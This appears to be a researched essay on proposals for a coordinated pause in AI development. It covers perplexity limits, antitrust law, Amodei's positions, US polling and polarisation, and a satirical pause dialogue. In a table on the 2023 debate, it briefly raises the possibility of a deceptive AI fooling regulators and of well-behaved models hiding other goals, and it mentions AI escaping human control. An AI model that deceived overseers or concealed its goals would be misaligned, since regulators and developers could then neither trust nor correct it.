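Companies that agreed to slow down would need a common measure of how far each had progressed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

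OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems (perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposes that companies agree on a limit and not pass it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for one way to set such a limit.

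Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Anthropic uses, and the whole difference arose after pretraining. He expects that companies would do more reinforcement learning if they could not improve their pretraining, which "may be a more dangerous path".

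In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less if companies moved their effort into stages that the limit does not cover.

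Half speed would still be a large slowdown compared with anything Anthropic has promised, and it would be easier for a company to risk than a full stop. By the arithmetic used earlier for countries, if a company three months ahead dropped to half speed, a rival that ignored the limit would take six months to catch up. That might be long enough to discover the cheating and respond.

Defection would be difficult to detect at present because each company tests its models on its own code. The scores therefore aren't comparable, and a company near the limit could make its model look weaker by choosing code that is harder to predict. Evaluators could avoid this by running one secret test on every company's models. Kaplan's reply also raises the idea of outside checks, which OpenAI's proposals leave out.

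### Agreeing without breaking the law

Researchers worked out how companies might pause together well before the events of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers hear of the result and pause related work too.
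4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the safeguards are adequate.

The third step protects an honest company from losing ground for testing its model properly and reporting the result. But a trailing company would have a reason to welcome bad results, since they would stop the leaders too. All the companies would also share an interest in tests that nobody fails, unless someone outside the industry set the tests.

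In the United States, a scheme like this may also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, because customers usually end up paying more or getting less. A joint promise to delay new models looks like such an agreement, and good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, and rejected the society's argument that competition would make buildings and bridges less safe.

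A company that decides by itself to slow down makes no agreement, so it can legally do what Anthropic did in November. The legal risk of coordinating therefore pushes companies towards acting alone, which achieves the least. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's help.

The government could remove the problem by permitting companies to cooperate, or by setting the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. Leicht thinks it would have to do both, first clearing the legal barriers and then writing the industry's consensus into law so that nobody can defect. In September he saw little chance of either, because Trump was not interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He also said that, on some readings of the law, the president could even use antitrust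 powers to stop companies from coordinating.

### What Amodei says about a pause

Amodei has prominently called for a slowdown, but in the November essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He considered it undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it leaves the judgment about safety to Anthropic.

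He was more open to a pause a week later. In a post on X on 6 December, he discussed a "truly global, verifiable pause", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He wrote that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

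The two statements are partly consistent. Amodei's first reason for opposing a pause, that it would let an authoritarian state build AI first, doesn't apply to a pause that includes China. His other two reasons still apply, since a global pause would delay the benefits just as much, and a person confident of building AI safely has less need of one. His December position is therefore somewhat more favourable to a mutual pause than his November essay, though EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he still doubts one could last.

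He considers a different outcome more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and use security measures and export controls to hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. This would require no agreement that either side could break. But each side would have to guess how much the other was slowing down, and the American controls might give Beijing a reason to speed up.

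Lifland and his colleagues would reverse the order. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and international agreement plays a much smaller part in his plan.

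## How the pause debate divides into camps

Amodei and Lifland can use estimates of risk and lead time to argue about when to stop and whom to wait for. But much of the public argument about a pause is more about which side the speaker belongs to than about such estimates.

The word "polarisation" can mean three things. In *issue polarisation*, opinions on a question move apart into opposed groups. In *party sorting*, opinions line up with party membership. This can happen without anyone changing their opinion, for example if supporters of a pause gradually join one party and opponents the other. *Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of people for belonging to the other side. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party's members from 0 to 100. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated that Americans rated their own party 27 points above the other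 in 1978 and 56 points above it in 2020.

The three are present to very different degrees in the argument over AI.

| | Issue polarisation | Party sorting | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Weak, since most people want slower development | Partial | Strong between the parties, but not measured for AI |
| Politicians | Strong on regulation | Incomplete, with divisions inside both parties | Visible in personal attacks |
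| AI specialists | Strong on a pause | Little evidence | Visible since 2023, but not measured |

### What Americans think of the pace

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent thought it was too fast, 27 percent thought it was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

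That is a gap of 22 points, but majorities of both parties are on the same side. Early in 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar gap on regulation, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans saying the government had done too little. The gap is smaller on some questions. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

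The same voters disagreed much more about the president. Forty percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Some of the apparent division over AI is therefore probably about Trump.

Neither party has a clear advantage with the public on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job. A New York Times/Siena poll the same month gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

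People who would accept a pause in AI development may prefer something milder if a pollster offers it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development outright, including 58 percent of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 percent of Trump voters. But when respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

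Wording also affected poll results in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation notes that YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. Another group found 51 percent support after telling people that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than a thousand, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, tried eight wordings of a question about federal oversight and found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. The public's preference for more caution holds across these wordings, but a single poll can't establish the exact level of support for a pause.

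### What mentioning China does

None of these polls asks people to compare a pause that China joins with one that it doesn't. The closest questions present Chinese progress as a possible downside of American caution. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The appeal of the word "careful" may have inflated the first figure.

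In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off more directly. A majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. Voters still care about the race. A majority in the firm's 2025 survey wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of adults consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

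America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than before. Half still wanted limits. The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the pollster wanted.

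A randomised experiment avoids that problem. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read a short news article:

- one quoted a senior national security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
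- one quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- one gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The article with Musk's warning reduced support for military investment by 27 percent. The other articles, including the one that urged Americans to stay ahead, had little effect.

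That is mildly encouraging for supporters of a pause, but the experiment was about weapons and is eight years old. It also can't isolate the effect of talking about a race, because even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning. A better test would ask one randomly chosen group about an American pause, another about a joint pause with China, and a third about a joint pause with inspections.

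### One word for several policies

If the public is not deeply divided, the camps must have other sources. One is that people use the word "pause" for different policies. In the online debate that the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023, every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to pause, partly because they had different policies in mind.

| Meaning of "pause" | Who defended it | A main objection |
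|---|---|---|
| An immediate stop of about six months | Nobody | Companies needed that long to prepare their next models anyway |
| A stop just before AI becomes dangerous | An anonymous researcher at a major AI company | Nobody may recognise the moment |
| A stop until regulators are ready | David Manheim and Thomas Larsen | A deceptive AI could fool the regulators |
| An indefinite stop | Rob Bensinger | Better hardware would make it ever harder to enforce |
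| No pause | Nora Belrose | Models that behave well may be hiding other goals |

Someone who rejects an indefinite stop might accept a stop until regulators are ready, but people arguing about either proposal may call it "a pause".

This debate showed issue polarisation but little sign of affective polarisation. Manheim said an opponent had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. He also agreed with Belrose that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People opposed a pause if they expected alignment to go well and supported one if they expected it to go badly. Manheim hoped that the two groups would eventually agree, because predictions can change as evidence comes in.

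### Answering the most extreme version

In his 2023 *Time* article calling for a complete halt, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The day after it appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. The open letter's proposal for a six-month pause had to compete for attention with a far more drastic one from someone who had not signed the letter.

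In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose quoted Yudkowsky's airstrike passage when predicting hostility between countries that paused and countries that didn't. The quotation was accurate, and the objection to Yudkowsky's plan is fair. It has much less force against Manheim's plan, which would use export restrictions against countries that stayed out. Belrose also predicted that the question of when to lift a pause would become a "culture war issue", with little connection to the state of safety research.

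### Present harms and future ones

The 2023 letter also drew criticism from people who wanted more control over AI companies. It cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who replied that the letter ignored harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, and hyped imaginary digital minds. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated material, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them.

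*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the conflict that followed as a fight between two stereotypes. In these stereotypes, "ethics" people care about bias, inequality and the abuse of power and think the excitement about AI is unjustified, while "alignment" people care about human extinction and think the problem is mainly technical. Many people fit neither description, and both groups distrust technology companies and want responsible development.

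The main substantive disagreement between the camps is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this nearly impossible see money spent on preventing it as taken from those whom AI harms today, while people who think it likely see a campaign limited to present harms as attending to minor problems while a disaster approaches. The disagreement also affects judgements of character, because people can easily mistake a warning that sounds absurd for a dishonest one.

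Each group had grievances of that kind. Critics of present harms complained that the other side had called their concerns dumb, and that companies had fired people for raising them. People worried about extinction complained that opponents had called their concerns a fetish and pseudo-religious, or traced them to eugenics. The essay does not name the people who commented on its drafts, and it withholds some references, because its writers thought the subject too sensitive. This is evidence of affective polarisation among specialists, though nobody had surveyed how many of them felt that way.

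One factual claim in the quarrel is that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The two causes therefore don't seem to compete for public concern, though they may still compete for research money and politicians' time.

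### How the China race became a political argument

Politicians had another reason to take sides, because the idea that America is in an AI race with China entered Washington years before anyone marched for a pause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates it to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for more government spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

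Both parties then used the race to justify different policies. Joe Biden's administration restricted chip sales to China. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on returning to office in January 2025, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with the order without asking whether China would do the same. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would let China take the lead.

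Transformer argues that the industry has overstated the race, since China's main plan for applying AI in its economy never mentions AGI. The publication discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so it is not neutral either. Chinese companies are competing with American ones regardless of their government's plan. But politicians could use the same race to defend both stricter chip controls and weaker safety rules, so believing in a race does not settle which policy to adopt.

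American talk of racing may also weaken the people in China most likely to support a joint pause. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, according to Transformer, a participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI plan, which describes a race for global dominance, made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safeguards.

### Donors and the president take sides

Political money has made the division more visible. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the campaign fund Leading the Future in August 2025. It has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour what it calls the pro-AI agenda. Transformer reports that Meta has started two funds of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

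Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had sponsored a state law on the safety of frontier models. The fund's advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. If its donors had believed that voters disliked AI regulation, they could have campaigned against his AI law instead. A group connected to Public First bought advertisements supporting him.

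Both networks give money to Republicans and Democrats, so their spending divides politicians over AI, but not neatly by party. There are similar signs in Congress and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill, although the White House wanted to limit such laws. The attorney general who asked a court to restrain OpenAI in Florida is a Republican.

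A president can send a stronger signal than any donor, but Republican voters do not seem to have simply followed Trump when he cited China to reject the industry's calls for a slowdown in mid-September 2026. In *Trump and AI*, a poll taken that same week, nearly three quarters of them put safety first, and about ten days later most still told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

Many may not have known where Trump stood. In the first of those polls, 42 percent of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first, and 30 percent weren't sure. No matching poll was taken before his remarks, so he may have persuaded some Republicans without persuading most.

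### Labels, and what happens to people in between

Labels make it easier to dismiss a position without examining it. "Doomer" originally suggested someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, but opponents also apply it to people who merely want safety tests. "Accelerationist" comes from a movement that celebrates faster technological progress. It can be just as misleading when applied to anyone who doubts that a pause would work. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together among the ideas of "the enemy", although the groups concerned with each had been fighting over the pause letter.

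Anthropic's experience shows that both sides can treat a middle position as disloyal. The company builds frontier models, supports export controls and asks for regulation. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of "fear-mongering" to get rules that would suit it, and eleven months later China's foreign ministry used much the same word for Amodei's appeal. Pause campaigners marched on its offices, and a researcher who resigned in September 2026 accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports. Some of these criticisms may be right, but a company gains little politically from a middle position when one side attacks it for asking for rules and the other for building AI.

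Senator Bernie Sanders met a similar reaction earlier in 2026, after discussing international cooperation on AI regulation with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Such attacks are especially damaging to a mutual pause, because negotiating one requires talking to Chinese officials, and if that counts as disloyalty, only a unilateral pause is left to debate.

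### How far voters might follow

Research on other subjects suggests that the public could still divide. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students one of two welfare plans, a generous one that paid a family with one child about $800 a month and a harsh one that paid $250. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the plan, they followed their party almost regardless of the plan's contents, and most believed they were judging it on its merits.

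Later work found party loyalty to be less of a barrier to persuasion. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans persuasive messages on 24 issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed. The leader's view often changed people's opinions more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive whether or not people knew their leader opposed it. A good argument for a joint pause could therefore still persuade Republicans after Trump had rejected one, though his opposition might cancel out the gain in support.

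Support for a policy also depends on who proposes it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Flores and colleagues (2022) tested support for policies among 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States. Politicians' endorsements divided people by party, while proposals from experts or from both parties together won broader support. AI specialists might win broader support for a pause in the same way, but the heads of AI companies are poorly placed to do so, since 74 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in them.

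People also tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are. *The Perception Gap* (2019), by the research group More in Common, found that Democrats and Republicans each thought about 55 percent of the other party held extreme views, when the real figure was about 30 percent. People who followed the news most were among the least accurate. Ahler and Sood (2018) found equally large mistakes about who belongs to each party. For example, Americans thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2 percent did.

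None of these studies was about a pause in AI development. It is a reasonable guess that critics overestimate how many campaigners want America to stop alone, and that campaigners overestimate how many critics want no rules at all, but nobody in this debate has published figures that would confirm either guess. The AI polls show that majorities in both parties favour caution, even though the president rejects a slowdown. We can only infer whether those majorities would survive a long campaign in which one party adopted the pause and the other opposed it.

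### Did alarming warnings cause a backlash?

Amodei blames part of the division on the people who warned most loudly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He thought they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his account, this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a cultural dispute, so that by 2025 politicians paid more attention to AI's opportunities than to its dangers.

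The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Companies were using China to argue against regulation as early as 2018. The industry's campaign against SB 1047, Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model all came shortly before or during the change Amodei describes. Extreme campaigners were also not the only people making claims that invited disbelief. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

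Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had already argued for the opposite approach in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares thinks that people who soften their warnings seem embarrassed by them, and that officials respond better to plain statements of the danger. The book he and Yudkowsky published that September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was very blunt, and it became a bestseller. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, praised it, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre and who remained sceptical that AI would cause extinction.

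That shows that a blunt warning can reach people outside the usual camp, but not that it changes many minds. The events of September 2026 are not a clearer test, because the Anthropic researcher's resignation and Amodei's essay came within days of each other, and nobody can separate the effect of the researcher's blunt warning from that of Amodei's measured one. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although 73 percent were concerned that it might threaten human survival.

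Both sides could be partly right if blunt warnings win public attention but are also easy for hostile politicians to attack. Amodei's account describes politicians in Washington better than it describes the public. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

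## What happens to the objection when its holders are dismissed as unreasonable

Supporters of a pause often complain that critics do not listen to what they propose. Scott Alexander turned the complaint into a satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. A supporter suggests that the United States negotiate a joint pause with China, and an opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter explains that both countries would stop, and the opponent repeats the objection. The opponent uses "unilateral" or "unilaterally" in eight of ten speeches and calls the proposal close to treason. At the end someone cuts the opponent's microphone.

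Alexander gives the better objections to the supporter, who raises them hoping for a real argument and then has to answer them alone.

| Worry the supporter raises | The supporter's answer | What an informed opponent could have replied |
|---|---|---|
| China would refuse | China is behind, so it has more reason to stop; talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well; a framework could wait for a warning shot | A freeze that kept China behind would look like containment |
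| China would cheat | Each country would monitor the other's data centres with a light touch, and "the math mostly works out" | The supporter shows no maths, and a run inside a known data centre is hard to spot |
| The world would lose AI's benefits | Agreed red lines would start the pause and green lines would end it | The two governments might disagree about whether AI had reached a line |
| People would lose their chatbots | Only training would stop | Inspectors can't yet tell training from ordinary use without intrusive checks |

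A supporter who promises both light monitoring for cheating and uninterrupted chatbot services will probably have to give up one of them, because the two are hard to combine. An opponent who had been listening would have asked which promise the supporter would drop.

The opponent's position is also more reasonable than it sounds if it assumes, without saying so, that China would cheat and nobody would catch it. Someone who is sure of this expects any joint pause to become unilateral in practice, and several readers said in the comments that they believed this. Replying that the pause would be mutual doesn't answer them, because the disagreement is about whether cheating would be detected. The opponent ought to state this assumption, and the supporter could ask about it.

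### The quarrel in the comments

Many readers called the dialogue a straw man. Some thought it showed contempt for people who oppose a pause, and several longtime readers said it was less fair than Alexander's usual writing. Others defended it, pointing to commenters on the same page who agreed with the opponent. Alexander replied that he had meant "every" as a joke, but that about 80 percent of the anti-pause articles he had read followed this pattern, and he wanted the next person who used it to know it was unacceptable.

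When asked for examples, Alexander gave six, including newspaper columns, a one-minute video clip and a page of search results. He admitted that he had seen only the headline and subtitle of one. A reader who went through the six accepted that two relied on China alone, though without reading them in full. Three others made further arguments, such as that a pause would delay medical benefits. The reader left out the sixth, an article that neither of them could open. These examples show that some opponents rely on China alone, but they do not support a figure of 80 percent.

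One defender claimed that discussions with Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had gone almost word for word like the dialogue. Their public statements are a poor match, though both men may argue differently in private. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, but he also argued at length that AI has no goals of its own and that fearing it will decide to kill people is a "category error". He rejects the danger itself, so even a treaty that China kept perfectly would not win him over. Sacks complained that Joe Biden's order on AI safety was one-sided, which was accurate because a presidential order binds only Americans.

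Another reader supplied a better match, an article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It says that stopping AI development would be neither realistic nor desirable, especially when America's adversaries will not slow down. It does not mention the possibility of asking them to.

### Straw man or weak man

A *straw man* is a distorted version of an opponent's view that someone attacks instead of the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described a second unfair tactic, the *weak man*. The critic accurately reports an opposing view, but picks the poorest version that anyone holds and acts as if refuting it refuted all the others.

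The dialogue is partly a weak man and partly a straw man. People do answer proposals for a joint pause by saying that China would not stop, so the position is real, but making it stand for "every debate" is a weak man. The opponent's failure to understand the word "mutual" after repeated explanations is a caricature, and to that extent a straw man. Alexander does mention stronger objections, which a pure weak man would leave out, but the supporter answers each in a few sentences and nobody presses them further. Alexander had himself warned against weak men in a 2014 essay, *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, and readers reminded him of it.

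Answering a bad argument that many people use isn't a fallacy. If Alexander had written that most newspaper columns against a pause ignore the possibility of a treaty, and that better critics make other arguments, his point would have been fair and checkable.

Critics of a pause commit the same two errors. Describing a proposed treaty as a unilateral pause is a straw man. Answering only Public Citizen's lawsuit, which would bind only American companies, and then declaring all pauses refuted is a weak man. Alexander has faced this kind of complaint too. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen accused him of "a gross misrepresentation" of Cowen's views on AI, partly because he had not considered "the all-critical China argument". Cowen then complained about the negative bias of "long-worded, rationalist treatments" of the subject, which criticises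 a type of writer and does not address the argument.

### Would supporters pause anyway?

The best reply in the comments was to accept that campaigners ask for a joint pause, but to ask what they would want if China said no. America would then have to choose between pausing alone and carrying on. One reader thought the answer was clear from the campaigners' rhetoric, because people who publish a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumably want their own country to stop whatever happens. Another argued that if campaigners say they want China on board but spend their time supporting limits on American data centres, they are in effect campaigning for a unilateral pause.

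The quotations in the dialogue don't settle this. PauseAI says it is "primarily" asking for an international pause, which doesn't rule out asking for something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that having one's own country stop alone is not the goal, but someone who thinks so could still prefer that to no pause at all. A commenter who volunteers for PauseAI wrote more directly that a unilateral pause would be much safer than racing ahead, and that campaigners would naturally go part of the way towards one while working for a treaty.

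The suspicion is partly correct, at least about some supporters, but the book's title is weak evidence for it. If a system built by anyone kills everyone, an American pause that China ignores only postpones the disaster until China builds one. The PauseAI volunteer described a unilateral pause without a treaty as a slower way to die. Someone who believes the title literally has a mild preference for stopping alone and a very strong one for a treaty.

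Campaigners could remove most of the doubt by publishing what they would ask for if negotiations failed. The AI Futures Project has done this by saying that American companies should resume work if China races. Critics may disagree with that plan, but they can't call it a disguised surrender.

### Naive, treasonous, a cult

Pause supporters receive at least as much contempt as they show. In the same 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult. Peter Thiel, another prominent technology investor, suggested in lectures in 2025 that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Conservatives attacked Bernie Sanders merely for discussing regulation with two Chinese scientists.

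One reader of the dialogue took the suspicion further. The reader argued that China loses without a pause, whether America wins the race safely or AI destroys the world, so people who call for a pause are serving Chinese interests. The reader concluded that Americans should assume many of these people work for China, and that it would be better to block any discussion or negotiation.

The first step is partly right, since a country that is behind has more reason to want both sides to stop. But by the same argument, anyone who supports a policy that a rival also likes is the rival's agent, including the American negotiators who signed arms-control treaties with Moscow. The argument also leaves out the terms of the agreement. A real agent of Beijing would want an agreement that China could break unnoticed, and would try to keep inspectors out. MIRI's draft, with its strict controls on chips,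 does the opposite. Critics who suspect a campaigner of serving China can check the inspection clauses and ask for stricter ones.

Calling campaigners "naive" is more reasonable, and often correct, because some of them do talk as if verification were a solved problem. But critics who make this charge should say which verification method would fail. When they use it to end the conversation, it discredits a carefully designed agreement as much as a vague one, so campaigners gain nothing by working out the details.

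### What gets lost

The most direct effect of dismissing objectors is that their strongest objections go unanswered. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 online debate, opposes even a global one, because any world government able to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Alexander's dialogue doesn't address that objection. In a discussion under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose asked whether simply disagreeing about a policy's likely effects is a "straw man". It isn't, but a supporter who assumes that all critics have misread the proposal will mistake such a disagreement for another misreading.

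Undecided readers may go by tone because they can't assess the evidence. One reader without strong views found some of the supporter's points useful but would not have shown the dialogue to anyone on the other side, because it would insult them. Another became more suspicious of supporters after reading it. A third, who knew little about AI, encountered some of the arguments for the first time. Blog commenters are not a fair sample of readers, so we can't tell from these reactions how common each one is.

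Dismissal may also drive away people whose knowledge the debate needs. In an online discussion among people who work on AI safety, one participant had heard from AI developers who found such forums hostile and struggled to take part, even when they felt they should. Another had suggested that Anthropic invite someone to its offices to argue about how hard alignment is, and an employee answered that the last guest or two had been dismissive. The participant who made the suggestion suspected that the company was also insulating itself from criticism. Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for them is a handful of conversations.

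Once people stop trusting each other, they argue about motives, which are much harder to check than claims about chips. Engineers can test whether inspectors would detect a training run, but they can't test whether a campaigner secretly hopes America will stop alone, or whether an investor secretly cares only about profit. Even a proven bad motive wouldn't show that the argument was wrong, because an investor who stands to lose money from a pause may still be right that China would cheat.

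The reader who wanted to block negotiations shows that this can end with people preventing a test of their own prediction. The obvious way to test whether China would agree is to make it an offer, and someone who opposes the offer because "China would never agree" rules out the only evidence that could prove them wrong. There is little sign of this between the governments themselves, since Washington and Beijing opened their dialogue in 2026 even though Trump had rejected a slowdown. Individual politicians are more exposed, and after what happened to Sanders, a senator might reasonably decide not to meet any Chinese scientists.

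The same comment section also shows the alternative. One reader asked politely how either country could be even 90 percent certain that the other had stopped. Others replied with ten methods of detection, from thermal satellite images to checks on chip factories. A critic answered that a military could defeat all ten with older chips, scattered sites, a secret budget and heavy penalties for whistleblowers. Someone else suggested that China could train a model using a small share of the battery power of its citizens' phones, and others explained why slow connections and unsuitable chips would make that nearly useless. Neither side won, but readers could learn from the exchange which kinds of cheating to worry about.

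### Experiments on hostility and how to reduce it

Psychologists have studied these habits in other conflicts. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges ran five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants rated how far each side was motivated by love of its own group or hatred of the other. They tended to see their own side as acting from love and the other side as acting from hate. In the last study, this bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately, which suggests that people can judge their opponents more fairly when they have a reason to.

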